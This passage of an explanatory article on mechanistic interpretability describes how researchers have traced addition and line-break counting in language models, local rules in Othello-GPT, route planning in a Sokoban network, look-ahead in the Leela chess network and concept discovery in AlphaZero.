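| 2 | 0° | 180° | 180° | odd |
| 5 | 72° | 288° | 0° | multiple of 5 |
| 10 | 216° | 324° | 180° | ends in 5 |
| 100 | 129.6° | 212.4° | 342° | about 95 |

On the last circle, neighbouring numbers are only 3.6° apart. As in modular addition, the other circles help to separate them.

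In GPT-J, attention heads, mostly in layers 9 to 14, move the helices for a and b to the last position. MLPs in layers 14 to 18 then build a helix for a + b, and later MLPs convert it into an answer. Kantamneni and Tegmark also fitted waves to the inputs of the 4,587 most important neurons. When they replaced the real inputs with the fitted values and held all other neurons at their averages, the model kept about 75% of the performance it had with the real inputs.

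They could not find the step that turns the helices for a and b into the one for a + b. They suspect the model uses the trigonometric identities from the clock algorithm, but allow that the clock may be one of several methods working together. The evidence for the clock algorithm was weaker in Llama than in the other two models.

### Whether the accounts conflict

Much of the evidence for these two accounts is compatible, although *Addition in Four Movements* (2025) places them in opposing camps, one algorithmic and one heuristic. The studies behind both accounts examined GPT-J and Pythia-6.9B. A neuron that reads a wave with a period of 10 and is active only near its peak will respond to every sum ending in, say, 5. Nikankin and colleagues would classify this neuron as a rule about the last digit, while Kantamneni and Tegmark would describe it as reading from the helix.

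Haiku's paths fit both descriptions. The last-digit path matches the circle with a period of 10, and the size path matches the straight line and the circle with a period of 100. Ameisen and colleagues say their results broadly agree with the heuristics account and complement the helix account. However, some of the important features they found respond to numbers that begin with particular digits, such as 9 or 95, and waves do not describe these features well.

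The two accounts differ on whether the parts form a single algorithm, which depends on the step that Kantamneni and Tegmark could not find. GPT-J is using the clock algorithm if it multiplies cosines and sines, but something closer to a memorised table if it looks up pairs of digits. Its numbers could lie on circles in either case, so finding the circles does not show which method it uses. *Convergent Evolution* (2026) reports that wave-like representations of numbers appear in all the language models it examined, but that models trained on single-token addition can learn different strategies.

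These accounts also cover only sums that the model answers in one token. A model that produces a long sum digit by digit has to keep track of carries. *The Shape of Addition* (2026) traces most wrong digits in such sums to mistakes in an internal carry. A digit that is too low by one suggests a missing carry, and a digit that is too high by one suggests an extra carry. *Separators Make Carry Propagation Learnable* (2026) describes a small transformer trained on multiplication that stores the carry at a blank space before each digit of the answer. Some networks therefore use something like the method Haiku described.

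### Counting characters in a line

Many texts that language models learn from, such as emails and source code, have a maximum line width. To predict where a line ends, a model has to work out how many characters are left and whether the next word will fit. This is difficult because the model receives tokens of different lengths, with no indication of how many characters each contains.

Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku predicts line breaks in fixed-width text. They wrapped prose at widths from 15 to 150 characters, and by the third line the model predicted the breaks well at every width. In one example, the width was 50 characters and the current line had 42. The next word, "aluminum", needed ten more with its space and full stop, so the model started a new line.

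The researchers found ten features for the number of characters so far in the line. Each responds to a range of counts, such as 35 to 55 or 45 to 65, and the ranges overlap. When they averaged the model's activations for each count from 1 to 150, the averages formed a smooth, twisting curve that lay almost entirely within six dimensions. The ten features mark points along this curve.

A curve has advantages over a straight line. To keep 150 counts far enough apart on a line, the model would need some very large activations. A curve can separate the counts while keeping them all at roughly the same distance from the origin, and the model can also rotate the curve.

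Rotation lets the model compare the count with the line width. It represents the width on a similar curve at the line-break token. Certain attention heads, which the researchers call boundary heads, rotate the curve for the count so that each count lines up with a slightly larger width. If the curves were simple circles, the attention score for a count i and a width k would be

score = cos(θ(i + ε − k))

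where θ is the angle between neighbouring counts and ε is the head's offset. The score is highest when exactly ε characters remain. With an offset of 5, for example, a count of 42 matches a width of 47, and a count of 92 matches a width of 97. This is the same kind of comparison that the clock algorithm uses to test whether c equals a + b.

A single attention head's output can be similar when 5 and 17 characters remain, so the model combines several heads with different offsets. Their total output distinguishes all the distances that matter. Later layers represent the remaining space and the length of the next word in nearly perpendicular directions, so a linear boundary can separate words that fit from words that do not.

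Removing the six dimensions that hold the count made predictions much worse only where the next token was a line break. Replacing the count on the "aluminum" line with a different one changed whether the model broke the line. Some of the counting heads also attend to the characters "@@", which mark positions in records of code changes. Inserting "@@" into the ordinary prose drew the heads' attention away from the previous line break and disrupted the prediction. Most of the other 179 character pairs tested had only moderate effects.

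The account has gaps, such as how the model settles on one width when earlier lines vary in length. *Chasing the Counting Manifold in Open LLMs* (Sinii and Balagansky, 2026) looked for the same behaviour in open models and found that size alone does not determine how well a model predicts line breaks.

### Why a list of features hides the rotation

An attribution graph for the "aluminum" line shows the comparison as links between features. For example, a feature for "the previous line had 40 to 60 characters" and one for "this line has 35 to 50" together cause an attention head to detect that the line is nearly full. This description is correct but covers only one combination of ranges. With ten features for the count and ten for the width, there would be a hundred pairs to examine, and listing them would not show that one rotation accounts for them all.

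Gurnee and colleagues call this added complexity of describing a computation in small pieces a "complexity tax". But they needed the features to discover the curve. They had first tried probes and patching alone and made little progress, partly because they did not know which quantities to look for. A simple probe could also have misled them, because one that assumed the count lay on a straight line predicted it with an R² of 0.985.

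### When there are too many rules to teach

Othello-GPT, a transformer with 25 million parameters, learned to predict legal moves in the board game Othello from lists of random legal moves. Its activations track the state of the board. A move is legal if it traps a straight line of the opponent's discs between the new disc and one of the player's own. *OthelloGPT learned a bag of heuristics* (Lin and colleagues, 2024) found that the network appears to track the board through many local rules. For example, if a player has just moved to A4, and B4 and C4 are occupied, then B4, C4 and D4 probably belong to that player. This rule is sometimes wrong, and later layers correct it. Single neurons in three of the layers reliably detected about three quarters of the 1,036 board patterns that can make a move legal. *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (Singh, Wen and colleagues,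 2025) described 913 of the 2,048 neurons in one layer fairly accurately with short sets of if-then rules. The other neurons may take part in computations that such rules do not capture.

If much of a network's skill consists of partial rules, a faithful description may be too long for a person to learn. Nikankin and colleagues' account of addition in one model involves 3,200 neurons, each with its own pattern and effect on the possible answers. Someone who learned them all could add numbers up to a total of 1,000, with occasional mistakes, whereas the schoolbook method fits on a page and works for numbers of any length.

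A long list of rules sometimes has a short summary. A reader of Lin and colleagues' report pointed out that an ordinary program for finding legal moves also performs a long series of local checks. If a computer performed them all at once, they might look unrelated, even though a few lines of code had generated them. Researchers know how to play Othello, so they can see that all 1,036 patterns follow from the one-sentence rule about trapping discs. If a network had learned from data that nobody understood, they would have to find the rule behind the list themselves.

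Gurnee and colleagues did find such a summary when they replaced pairs of features with a rotation. This was possible because they could easily measure the number of characters in a line and plot the model's activations against it. They expect this to be much harder for concepts with no obvious scale.

Other bundles of rules may have no short summary that is also accurate. "Estimate the size, then work out the last digit" is enough for learning a way of adding, but predicting a model's mistakes may require the details. Nikankin and colleagues found that the problems Llama 3 got wrong had more relevant neurons, on average, than the problems it got right, but those neurons gave slightly less total support to the correct answer. A list of the rules would show this difference only if it included the strength of each rule.

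## A planning procedure in a Sokoban network

Llama's arithmetic and Othello-GPT's predictions of legal moves seem to depend on hundreds or thousands of partial rules. Researchers needed only a handful of rules to describe much of how another network plans its moves in the puzzle game Sokoban, because that network applies the same weights at every square of the board.

In Sokoban, a player walks around a grid and pushes boxes onto targets. The player cannot pull boxes, so one wrong push can make a level impossible to solve. The training levels are 10 by 10 squares, including a border of walls, and have four boxes and four targets.

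*An Investigation of Model-Free Planning* (Guez, Mirza and colleagues, 2019) introduced the network, called a Deep Repeated ConvLSTM (DRC). Most later work uses the version DRC(3,3), which has three layers and runs through all of them three times before each move. Each run is called a *tick*. Each layer has 32 *channels*, which are grids with one number for each square of the board. *Kernels*, which are 3-by-3 grids of weights, compute a square's new value from the old values on that square and its eight neighbours. The channels keep their values between moves, so the network can continue an unfinished computation.

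The network learns by trial and error, with rewards for putting boxes on targets and finishing the level, and a small penalty for every step. This training is *model-free*, meaning the network is given no simulator of the game to plan with, and Guez and colleagues built no planning algorithm into its design. After a billion steps of training, the network solved 99% of new levels from the easiest set.

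### Signs of planning

Guez and colleagues made trained networks wait for up to ten steps at the start of a level, with the same picture of the board as input at each step. The networks then solved about 5% more of the medium-difficulty levels. It is not obvious why waiting would help a network that simply reacted to each position.

In *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024) trained their own DRC(3,3) and found that six waiting steps improved its performance by 4.7 percentage points. Early in a level, the player sometimes walked in a circle without touching a box. Forcing it to wait six steps removed about 75% of these circles, so the network had apparently learned to walk in circles to get more time to compute.

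Probes give more direct evidence. Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, trained probes to predict, for each square, whether the player would later push a box off it and in which direction. The predictions usually formed connected routes from boxes to targets, and they became more accurate while the network waited. In levels where one box had a short and a long route, the researchers added the probe's vectors to the activations to favour the long route. In the layer where this worked best, the network took the long route 80.6% of the time, compared with 4.1% for random vectors.

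In some of Bush and colleagues' examples, routes grew forward from the boxes and backward from the targets at the same time. They compared this to *bidirectional search*, a standard method that works from both ends of a problem until they meet. Taufeeque and colleagues had tentatively concluded in 2024 that the network did not search, because they found no sign that it held several plans at once and compared their values. Neither team had worked out how the weights produce a plan.

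AI systems can repeat some of this research. In *Can AI Agents Make Open-Ended Scientific Discovery?*, Du and Chung (2026) gave a team of AI agents a trained Sokoban network and asked them, without web access, whether it plans. The agents missed the bidirectional planning but recovered 75.8% of Bush and colleagues' main findings on average, though the original paper may have been in the underlying models' training data.

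### Directions stored on squares

Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting learned search*, examined all 96 of the network's channels and labelled 75. Twenty channels store the directions of future box pushes, ten store the player's future moves, and 29 combine several directions. The researchers call these 59 the *path channels*.

A high value at a square in a "box right" channel means that when a box is on that square, the player will push it right. The network therefore represents a route as a trail of squares, each pointing to the next. Short-term channels cover roughly the next ten steps, and long-term channels cover steps about ten to fifty ahead. The network needs both when two boxes will cross the same square in different directions. The direction for the later box stays in a long-term channel until the first box has passed, then moves to a short-term one.

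### How the network builds a route

The kernels between path channels extend these trails. Leaving out many details of the layer, the value R of "box right" at column x changes roughly as follows:

R′(x) = squash[ a·R(x) + f·R(x−1) + b·R(x+1) + t·T(x) − w·O(x) + S(x) ]

The term with f extends a route forward from the square on the left, and the term with b extends one backward from the square on the right. T collects values from nearby "up" and "down" channels, which lets a route turn a corner. O is the total for the other directions on the same square, and S contains signals from the board. "Squash" keeps the result within fixed limits.

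Routes begin because S is positive near boxes and targets. They run straight before they turn because f and b are larger than t. Obstacles contribute negative values, which stop routes from continuing through walls. The terms that extend a route also carry these negative values back along it, so a route that leads to a dead end fades. The term with w makes the directions on a square suppress one another until only the strongest is left.

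Here is a small board, with walls all round it:

| | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | floor | floor | floor | floor |
| 2 | floor | box | floor | wall |
| 3 | floor | floor | wall | wall |
| 4 | floor | floor | floor | target |

If the player pushes the box right, to C2, it is stuck there for good. The procedure avoids this mistake in five stages:

| Stage | Change in the path channels |
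|---|---|
| 1 | "Down" and "right" become active at B2, under the box. "Right" becomes active at C4, because a push from there reaches the target. |
| 2 | The routes from the box extend to B3 and C2. The route from the target extends back to B4. |
| 3 | The route through B3 meets the target's route at B4. The route through C2 runs into the wall at D2, where "right" becomes negative. |
| 4 | The negative value spreads back to C2 and then to B2. |
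| 5 | "Down" suppresses "right" at B2, which leaves the plan: down, down, right, right. |

The real network starts with segments several squares long and carries out many of these steps at once. It also has to move the player, so other kernels copy the box's route into the player's channels, shifted one square to where the player must stand to push. The player's channels then build a route from the player to that square in the same way. A last group of channels picks out the direction stored on the player's square, and the output layer turns that direction into a move.

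### Interventions on routes and channels

Taufeeque and colleagues tested the competition between directions on a level with two equally good routes, one starting down and the other right. Both routes were active at first, but within a few ticks only the one starting down remained active. When the researchers removed the kernels connecting the two directions, both routes stayed active.

The researchers tested the pruning on a 20-by-20 level in which the route from the target first runs into a dead end. Negative values then spread back from the wall, and the route took another branch. When the researchers made the values at the wall positive, the network planned a route through the wall. They repeated this change in cases from 512 levels where a route had suddenly weakened next to a negative value. The change prevented the weakening 85.1% of the time in long-term channels but only 48.9% in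 short-term ones, where negative values also have other uses.

Another experiment tested where the network keeps its plan between moves. The researchers replaced the contents of some channels with what the network would compute from the previous picture alone, which erased anything it had worked out earlier. Erasing the 59 path channels cut the solve rate by 57.6%, while erasing the other 37 channels cut it by 10.5%. The number of channels accounts for only part of the difference, since erasing 37 randomly chosen path channels still cut the rate by 41.3%.

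They also edited channels during 10,000 moves to make the player do something different. This succeeded 86.3% of the time with the box channels and 53.2% with the player's channels, which affect the move only when the player isn't pushing a box. The 2024 probes had scored 82.5% and 20.7%, respectively. Editing the channels that select the next move succeeded about 99% of the time, but this is little evidence about planning because those channels are so close to the output.

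Four more networks, trained from different random starting weights, also developed short-term and long-term path channels, as well as kernels that extend routes in both directions. Most had the same pattern of competition. The researchers labelled the channels in these networks automatically, using a method that agreed only moderately with their manual labels for the original network.

### Larger boards and longer routes

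The account also explains why the network fails on larger levels. The 2024 study replaced the original output layer, which only fits 10-by-10 boards, with a small probe that reads the next move. With this probe, the network could solve simple zig-zag levels up to 15 by 15 squares but no larger, however long it ran. The later work showed that the values weaken as a route gets longer, and on large boards they fade out after 10 to 15 squares.

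Taufeeque and colleagues therefore multiplied the weights that update the channels from one another by 1.2. Without further training, the network solved zig-zag levels up to 25 by 25 and a 40-by-40 version of the dead-end level. With a factor of 1.4, it failed the 40-by-40 level because the plan got stuck in a loop and the network could no longer prune it. Strengthening only the path channels' kernels, which extend the routes according to the researchers' account, worked less well. The experiment is therefore stronger evidence that the routes fade than that exactly these kernels extend them.

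The procedure does not measure route length, so it predicts that the network will take whichever route connects first, which is usually the shorter one. To separate length from timing, the researchers loaded two unfinished routes into the network, one 13 squares long and the other 7, each with two squares left to complete. The network took the longer route. When the long route had three squares left and the short one had two, it took the short one.

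### What remains unexplained

The procedure better describes how the network finds a route for one box than how it coordinates four, and the gap is large. Much of Sokoban's difficulty is in ordering the pushes, since one box can block another. The network sometimes pushes one box part of the way, moves a second and then returns to the first, which shortens the player's walk. Taufeeque and colleagues cannot explain how the network decides when to switch.

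Moving the player by one square, or slightly changing the shape of an obstacle, can change the plan for no apparent reason. Routes also tend to grow towards boxes and targets up to 10 or 15 squares away instead of spreading in every direction, and the cause is unknown. The 21 unlabelled channels, which seem to matter more on difficult levels, may explain some of this behaviour.

A stricter test would be to write the whole procedure as a program and count how often its plan matches the network's. Nanda and colleagues could do something similar for modular addition because they had a formula for the output. For Sokoban, the program would need rules for ordering the boxes, and nobody has recovered those rules.

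### Comparison with textbook search

Bush and colleagues' comparison with bidirectional search holds up in outline, but the network differs from the textbook method in several ways:

| | Textbook bidirectional search | Sokoban network |
|---|---|---|
| What it explores | Arrangements of the whole puzzle | Routes for each box separately |
| Order of work | Usually one arrangement at a time | All squares at once |
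| Dead ends | Drops the branch and tries another | Spreads negative values back along the route |
| Choice between plans | Compares their costs | Keeps the direction with the strongest value |

Whether this counts as search depends on the definition. In 2024 Taufeeque and colleagues counted a network as searching only if it generated several plans, predicted their outcomes and chose the one with the highest value. A year later they argued that the strength of a path channel serves as the value, which may be why a separate probe for value had found nothing. But this value measures a plan's quality poorly, as the choice of the 13-square route shows. In *Reverse-engineering a neural network that plans*, a set of conference slides, they call it "sort of a value function". *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, the version of the study published in 2026, describes the kernels as only part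 of a learned model of how moves change the board.

Even so, they classify the network as a *mesa-optimizer*, a trained system that itself searches for ways to reach a goal. Hubinger wanted people to use interpretability tools to rule out this kind of system before using a model as a microscope. The Sokoban work suggests that researchers can use such tools to find a search process in a network with 1.3 million parameters, at least when they already suspect there is one.

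Most parts of the procedure, including bidirectional search, are rediscoveries. The network's pruning resembles filling in the dead ends of a maze, and *A recurrent CNN finds maze paths by filling dead ends* describes an earlier network that learned to do this. Passing values between neighbouring squares was also an established way to find routes. Guez and colleagues compared their network with one that engineers had designed around this idea, and the engineered network solved only 56% of the easy Sokoban levels.

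The combination may be a new procedure for a solved task, but it does not give people a new capability. On the hardest levels, a larger DRC network solved 80% in under 48 minutes, while a conventional tree search guided by a small network solved 94% in ten hours. The learned method is fast, but anyone using it without the network would still have to work out how to coordinate the boxes.

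## Look-ahead in the chess network Leela

Unlike Sokoban, chess has an opponent whose replies a player must allow for. Leela Chess Zero, or Leela, is an open-source chess engine modelled on AlphaZero, a program that learned chess by playing against itself. Most of these studies examine the same Leela network, which has 15 layers and about 100 million parameters, many times more than the Sokoban network. Researchers have good evidence that this network uses look-ahead, but they know much less about how it does so. Look-ahead here means computing a move from a representation of moves that would follow it.

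### Monte Carlo tree search

Leela's network has two outputs. The *policy* gives a probability for each legal move, and the *value* estimates the chances of a win, a draw and a loss. In normal play, a separate program uses both to run a Monte Carlo tree search, which explores possible continuations. *Implicit Search via Discrete Diffusion* (2025) divides each round of the search into three stages:

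1. Selection: starting from the current position, the program follows promising moves until it reaches a position it has not evaluated.
2. Expansion and evaluation: the network evaluates the new position, and the program adds its legal moves to the tree.
3. Backup: the program passes the value back along the path and updates the average for every move on it. It reverses the sign at each turn, because a good position for one player is bad for the other.

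Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, give the rule for selection. At each position, Leela follows the move *a* with the highest

Q(a) + c · P(a) · √N / (1 + N(a))

Q(a) is the average value the search has found so far below move a, P(a) is the policy's probability for that move, and N(a) is the number of times the search has visited it. N is the total number of visits to all moves in the position, and c sets the weight of the second term.

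Suppose, using invented numbers, that c is 1 and the search has made 16 visits. A quiet move has a probability of 0.7, 12 visits and an average value of 0.1, so it scores 0.1 + 0.7 × 4/13 = 0.32. A sacrifice has a probability of only 0.1, but it has four visits and an average value of 0.5. It scores 0.5 + 0.1 × 4/5 = 0.58, so the search visits the sacrifice next. When the search ends, the engine plays the move with the most visits. In this way, as *Engineering Efficient Self-Play Chess* (2026) points out, search can correct the network's initial assessment.

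In training, the policy learns to predict what share of the search visits each move will get, so it has to approximate in one pass what the search found in hundreds of evaluations. It might do this by looking ahead internally or by learning which kinds of move tend to work.

### The policy network alone

Programmers wrote Leela's tree search, so its look-ahead isn't evidence of what the network learned. Researchers therefore switch the search off and study the policy network alone. *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner, Kapur and colleagues, 2024) cites a bot that ran a slightly smaller Leela policy network without search and reached ratings above 2600 in blitz and rapid games on Lichess. *Beyond Search-Imitation* (Miłosz, Duch and Grabowski, 2026) calls such networks master strength and avoids the term "grandmaster". The ratings come from fast online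 games and matches between engines, and nobody has tested the networks in slow games.

The network's design also makes it easier to study. It is a transformer with one token position for each of the board's 64 squares, and every square can attend to every other. The score of a move depends only on the final vectors at two squares, the one the piece leaves and the one it lands on (the *target square*). Jenner and colleagues guessed that the network might also store information about future moves at the squares those moves involve.

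### Choosing the puzzles

To find positions that are hard to solve without looking ahead, Jenner and colleagues started with 900,000 Lichess puzzles, each with one winning line. In one puzzle, White sacrifices a knight by moving it to g6, a black pawn captures it, and White's rook moves to h4, giving checkmate. Counting each player's turn as one move, the knight's move is the first and the rook's is the third.

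They discarded every puzzle in which a much weaker network, with 390,000 parameters, gave any of the winning side's moves a probability above 10%. They also required Leela to give each of those moves at least 50%, and the weak network to give the opponent's reply at least 50%. This left 22,500 puzzles.

These filters make look-ahead easier to detect, but the results cover only difficult tactical positions that have a forced line and that Leela solves. The results do not show how often Leela looks ahead in an ordinary game. The filters also favour sacrifices. In 83% of the remaining puzzles, the opponent's reply lands on the same square as the first move, compared with 47% before filtering. The effects described below are generally weaker in the other 17%.

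For activation patching, each puzzle needed a nearly identical position in which the winning move fails. A program tried small changes, such as removing a pawn or moving a piece. It kept those that cut Leela's probability for the winning move to below 10% but had little effect on the weak network's probability. From these, it chose the one that changed the weak network's output least. The patching therefore targets something that Leela detects and the weak network misses, which could be the result of looking ahead or a subtler pattern on the current board.

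### Evidence of look-ahead

The researchers patched one square in one layer at a time and measured the change in the log-odds of the winning move, ln(p/(1 − p)). In layer 10, replacing the vector at the third move's target square lowered the log-odds by 1.88 on average, enough to reduce a probability of 50% to 13%. Excluding the target squares of the first and third moves and the altered square, patching the most important square in each puzzle lowered the log-odds by only 0.55 on average.

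The important square in early layers is the one that differs between the two positions. In middle layers it is the third move's target, and in late layers it is the first move's target. In the example, information seems to pass from h4, where the rook will give mate, to g6, where the knight has to go now.

One attention head, L12H12, carries much of this information. In this head, the first move's target square often attends strongly to the third move's target square. Setting that attention weight to zero lowered the log-odds by more than 1.5 in over 10% of puzzles, while removing the head's other 4,095 weights together had much less effect. But in puzzles where the first two moves have different targets, removing the other weights had the larger effect, so the head may do something else in those cases.

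Other heads attend between squares that a particular type of piece could move between. The researchers counted 22 such heads for knights, 27 for bishops and 29 for rooks. If Leela uses these heads to compute what the rook would do on h4, blocking the information that the rook heads carry from h4 should lower the log-odds of the winning move. In longer puzzles, blocking the heads for the relevant piece lowered these log-odds by at least 1.5 in 60% of cases. Blocking the heads for other pieces had little effect.

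Finally, they trained a probe to predict the third move's target square from Leela's activations, given the target square of the first. It was right 92% of the time, compared with 15% for a probe on a network with random weights. The patching and ablation experiments show that Leela's choice of move also depends on this information.

### Longer lines and alternative moves

*Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) extended these tests to lines of five and seven moves. In most kinds of five-move puzzle, Leela's first move depended on the target square of the fifth, but the strength of this dependence varied widely. The seventh move had only a small effect, and a probe could predict its target square only slightly better from Leela than from a random network.

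L12H12 also carries information back from these later moves, most clearly when a piece lands on a square, the opponent captures it there, and the player next moves to a different square. This holds whether the sequence occurs at moves one to three or three to five, as we would expect if Leela reuses one mechanism at different depths. But L12H12 matters more in lines that end in checkmate, while another head, L12H17, matters more in other lines. Cruz could not determine whether the behaviour was true planning or sophisticated pattern matching.

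Jenner and colleagues followed only one line per puzzle, so they could not say whether Leela compares several lines. Cruz found about 600 puzzles, out of four million, in which Leela gave two first moves a probability of at least 30% each. Disrupting the third-move square of one line often made Leela more likely to choose the other. The network therefore represents the continuations of both moves. The result is weaker evidence that it compares their outcomes, because lowering the probability of one move leaves more for the other.

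### Solutions that the last layers override

Sandmann and colleagues asked which move Leela would choose if it stopped at an earlier layer. They set the outputs of all later heads and MLPs to zero and passed the result to the policy output, a technique called a *logit lens*. In one puzzle, Black wins by sacrificing a knight on g3. The probabilities of three moves change as follows:

| Move | Layer 6 | Layer 9 | Layer 12 | Layer 13 | Final |
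|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knight to g3 (wins) | 27% | 19% | 28% | 49% | 88% |
| Queen to g1 | 23% | 49% | 3% | 2% | under 1% |
| Rook to h6 | 3% | 9% | 52% | 10% | under 1% |

In this puzzle, the winning move falls behind and then recovers. In other puzzles, it ranks first in a middle layer but not in the final output. Using filters like those of Jenner and colleagues, Sandmann and colleagues collected 8,648 of these "forgotten" puzzles, along with 23,601 that Leela solved. Of the forgotten puzzles, 87% involve a sacrifice and 46% end in checkmate. Leela usually plays a quiet move instead.

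The earlier tests gave similar results on these positions, which suggests that look-ahead still works in them. The third move's target square was still unusually important, and cutting the single link in L12H12 still lowered the log-odds by more than 1.5 in over 10% of puzzles. A probe found the third move's target 79% of the time, compared with 90% in the solved puzzles. In 63% of the forgotten puzzles, the winning move was still ahead after the last attention layer, so the MLP that follows must have put another move ahead of it.

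To see what the late layers favour, the researchers used measures of king safety and threats from an older version of the chess engine Stockfish. For each layer, they calculated the average change in a measure c over the legal moves m, weighted by the probability π(m) that the layer gives each move:

Δc = Σ π(m) · [c(after m) − c(before m)]

Late layers put more weight on protecting the player's own king and reducing the opponent's threats. The researchers found a direction in the activations that increases the preference for reducing threats, and steered against it at layer 13. This recovered 71.7% of the forgotten puzzles, none of which they had used to choose the steering setting. On a general set of 10,000 puzzles, the same steering made the network solve 519 puzzles it had previously failed and fail 129 it had previously solved. Steering with random directions helped much less.

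The result supports the idea that a preference for safe play causes the override. But the steering does more than undo the override, since with it Leela also solved 34% of the puzzles in the general set that it had not solved at any layer without steering. The researchers do not describe how the last MLP implements the preference.

### Why the override is hard to remove

The policy's training did not directly teach it to reject these solutions. Sandmann and colleagues ran, on the forgotten puzzles, the same tree search that was used in training, and the search gave the winning move an average of 93% of its visits. Such positions are probably too rare in training to correct a preference that usually helps.

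The last layer is very useful in ordinary play. In a tournament between the layers, the full network was rated 2268 and the second-to-last layer only 1670. Miłosz and colleagues trained a newer Leela network, BT4, on puzzles alone and raised its accuracy from 93.9% to 96.8%. In 1,000 games against the original, however, it won 169 and lost 730.

Finding an algorithm in a network is therefore not enough to predict what the network will do. Researchers who knew only about the look-ahead would wrongly predict that Leela plays the winning move in the forgotten puzzles. They would also need to know how strongly the result of the look-ahead competes with the preference for safety.

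Conversely, Leela may find the right move in its middle layers and still output a wrong one. Someone using Leela to learn about chess might learn more from the middle layers than from the output in these "forgotten" puzzles, but would need a way to recognise them. Checking the output against an earlier layer is unreliable, because even in the puzzles that Leela solves, the second-to-last layer chooses the right first move only 77% of the time. The full tree search is a more reliable check. With a limit of 800 evaluated positions, the engine plays the right move in 98% of the forgotten puzzles.

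### Tracing a missed checkmate

The methods described so far test squares and heads that researchers have chosen in advance. Lin, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer*, instead broke up all of BT4's layers into sparse parts. They replaced the MLPs with transcoders and the attention layers with *low-rank sparse attention* (Lorsa). Each Lorsa feature has its own attention pattern and carries a single number to square i:

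z(i) = Σ A(i,j) · (w · x(j))

Here x(j) is the vector at square j, w is the direction the feature reads, and A(i,j) is how strongly square i attends to square j. The terms of the sum show which squares the feature's activity came from.

To trace a move, the researchers ablated each active feature and measured the change in the move's probability. They kept the most influential features, then measured how ablating each one changed later features. The resulting *reasoning pathway* resembles an attribution graph, except that attention can change during the tests instead of staying frozen.

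The main case is a position in which White can checkmate immediately by capturing a pawn on h7 with the queen. BT4 gives this move a probability of only 28.8%, less than it gives another capture. The pathway includes features that carry information from White's bishop on d3, which guards h7. Strongly subtracting these features reduced the probability of the mate to 0.7%.

Another feature marks the squares that Black's rook on f7 defends along its row. The feature is active on g7, where a black knight blocks the rook, but not on h7. Copying its activity to h7, as if the rook defended the pawn there, reduced the probability of the mate to 9.3%. BT4 thus represents the facts that make the move checkmate but still undervalues it.

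The researchers traced the problem to White's own pawn on g2, which has no bearing on the mate. Removing the pawn from the board and ablating the feature that detects it had nearly the same effect:

| Move | Original | Pawn removed | Pawn feature ablated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Queen takes h7 (checkmate) | 28.8% | 91.7% | 90.6% |
| Pawn takes g7 | 35.8% | 0.3% | 1.2% |
| Queen takes d7 | 26.1% | 0.6% | 0.3% |

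Lin and colleagues propose that the pawn makes White's queen seem protected and the position seem stable, which favours cautious moves. The pawn's influence is clear, but their tests of these intermediate steps found much smaller effects, so the steps account for little of it. Steering against a feature linked to queen exchanges raised the probability of the mate by only 3.6 percentage points. Copying a feature for threats from Black's rook to g7 lowered the probability of the pawn capture by 3.2 points.

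The case is also unusual, since BT4 solves more than 99% of mates in one. The sparse parts are imperfect copies, with errors up to 30% as large as a layer's output.

In another position, the pathway shows look-ahead in more detail than the earlier studies did. White sacrifices a knight on g6 to prepare a rook mate on h4, and features for the rook's attack on h4 feed into features on g6. Across many positions, the pathways for BT4's top two moves shared only about 7% of their most important features, which suggests that the network evaluates candidate moves largely in parallel. But some separation is expected because the network calculates each move's score from different squares.

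### What is missing from the account

Nobody has written down Leela's procedure in a form that a person or a program could run. Jenner and colleagues state that they do not precisely describe how the look-ahead works, and later studies describe more parts of it without combining them into a complete procedure. A complete procedure would have to specify how the network chooses which lines to follow, how it judges the resulting positions, and when a safer move overrides the result.

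The formula above specifies the tree search around the network fully enough that a programmer could write it. But the search depends on the network's policy and value for every position it evaluates, so copying it doesn't recover most of what Leela has learned, which remains in the network.

Chess players have always looked ahead, so Leela's look-ahead is a rediscovery. Anything new in Leela would more likely lie in how it picks out good lines without a large search, which is the part researchers have recovered least. The next section covers another approach, teaching players individual ideas from AlphaZero without recovering the procedure that uses them.

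## AlphaZero's strategy taught to chess grandmasters

The studies of Leela mostly concern tactics, which are short forced sequences that win a piece or end in checkmate. Strategy covers longer plans, such as moving pieces to better squares before an attack, and is harder to judge because the benefit may come many moves later. Researchers at Google DeepMind have tried to extract strategic ideas from AlphaZero, the program Leela is modelled on, and teach them to some of the world's best players.

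### Human concepts in AlphaZero

McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2022), in *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero*, investigated whether AlphaZero, which had never seen a human game, had learned the concepts that people use. They trained probes on every layer of the network, at many points in its training, using 100,000 positions from human games. Some of the concepts came from Stockfish, and they programmed another 116 themselves.

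Many concepts became readable after about 32,000 of the million training steps. The researchers fitted a simple formula that predicted AlphaZero's judgement of a position from the concepts, to see which ones mattered. Material (the total worth of the pieces) and space were the first to gain weight in the formula, and king safety, threats and mobility became important later. Before seeing these results, Vladimir Kramnik, a former world champion and co-author, compared games between successive versions of AlphaZero. He also found that it first learned what the pieces are worth and then improved at judging attacks on the king.

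These probes could find only concepts that people already had, and they left much of the network unexplained. Most concepts became no easier to read after about the tenth of its 20 main layers. When McGrath and colleagues searched the later layers for patterns without choosing concepts in advance, they could not explain most of what they found. *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess* (Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar change in a chess transformer with 270 million parameters, whose early layers encoded human concepts with up to 85% accuracy but whose deeper layers did so with only 50% to 65%. The deeper layers may store the same concepts in a form that is harder to read, but they are also a natural place to look for ideas that people lack.

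### Directions that separate good plans from worse ones

*Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2025) looked for such ideas without naming them first. It assumed that AlphaZero follows a plan because the plan increases or avoids something, and that a direction in the network's activations represents that something.

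For a given position, AlphaZero's tree search produces a preferred line of play and others that it considers worse. Let z⁺(t) be the network's activations after t moves of the preferred line, and z⁻(t) the activations after t moves of a worse one. The researchers looked for the vector v that solves this problem:

minimise |v₁| + |v₂| + … 
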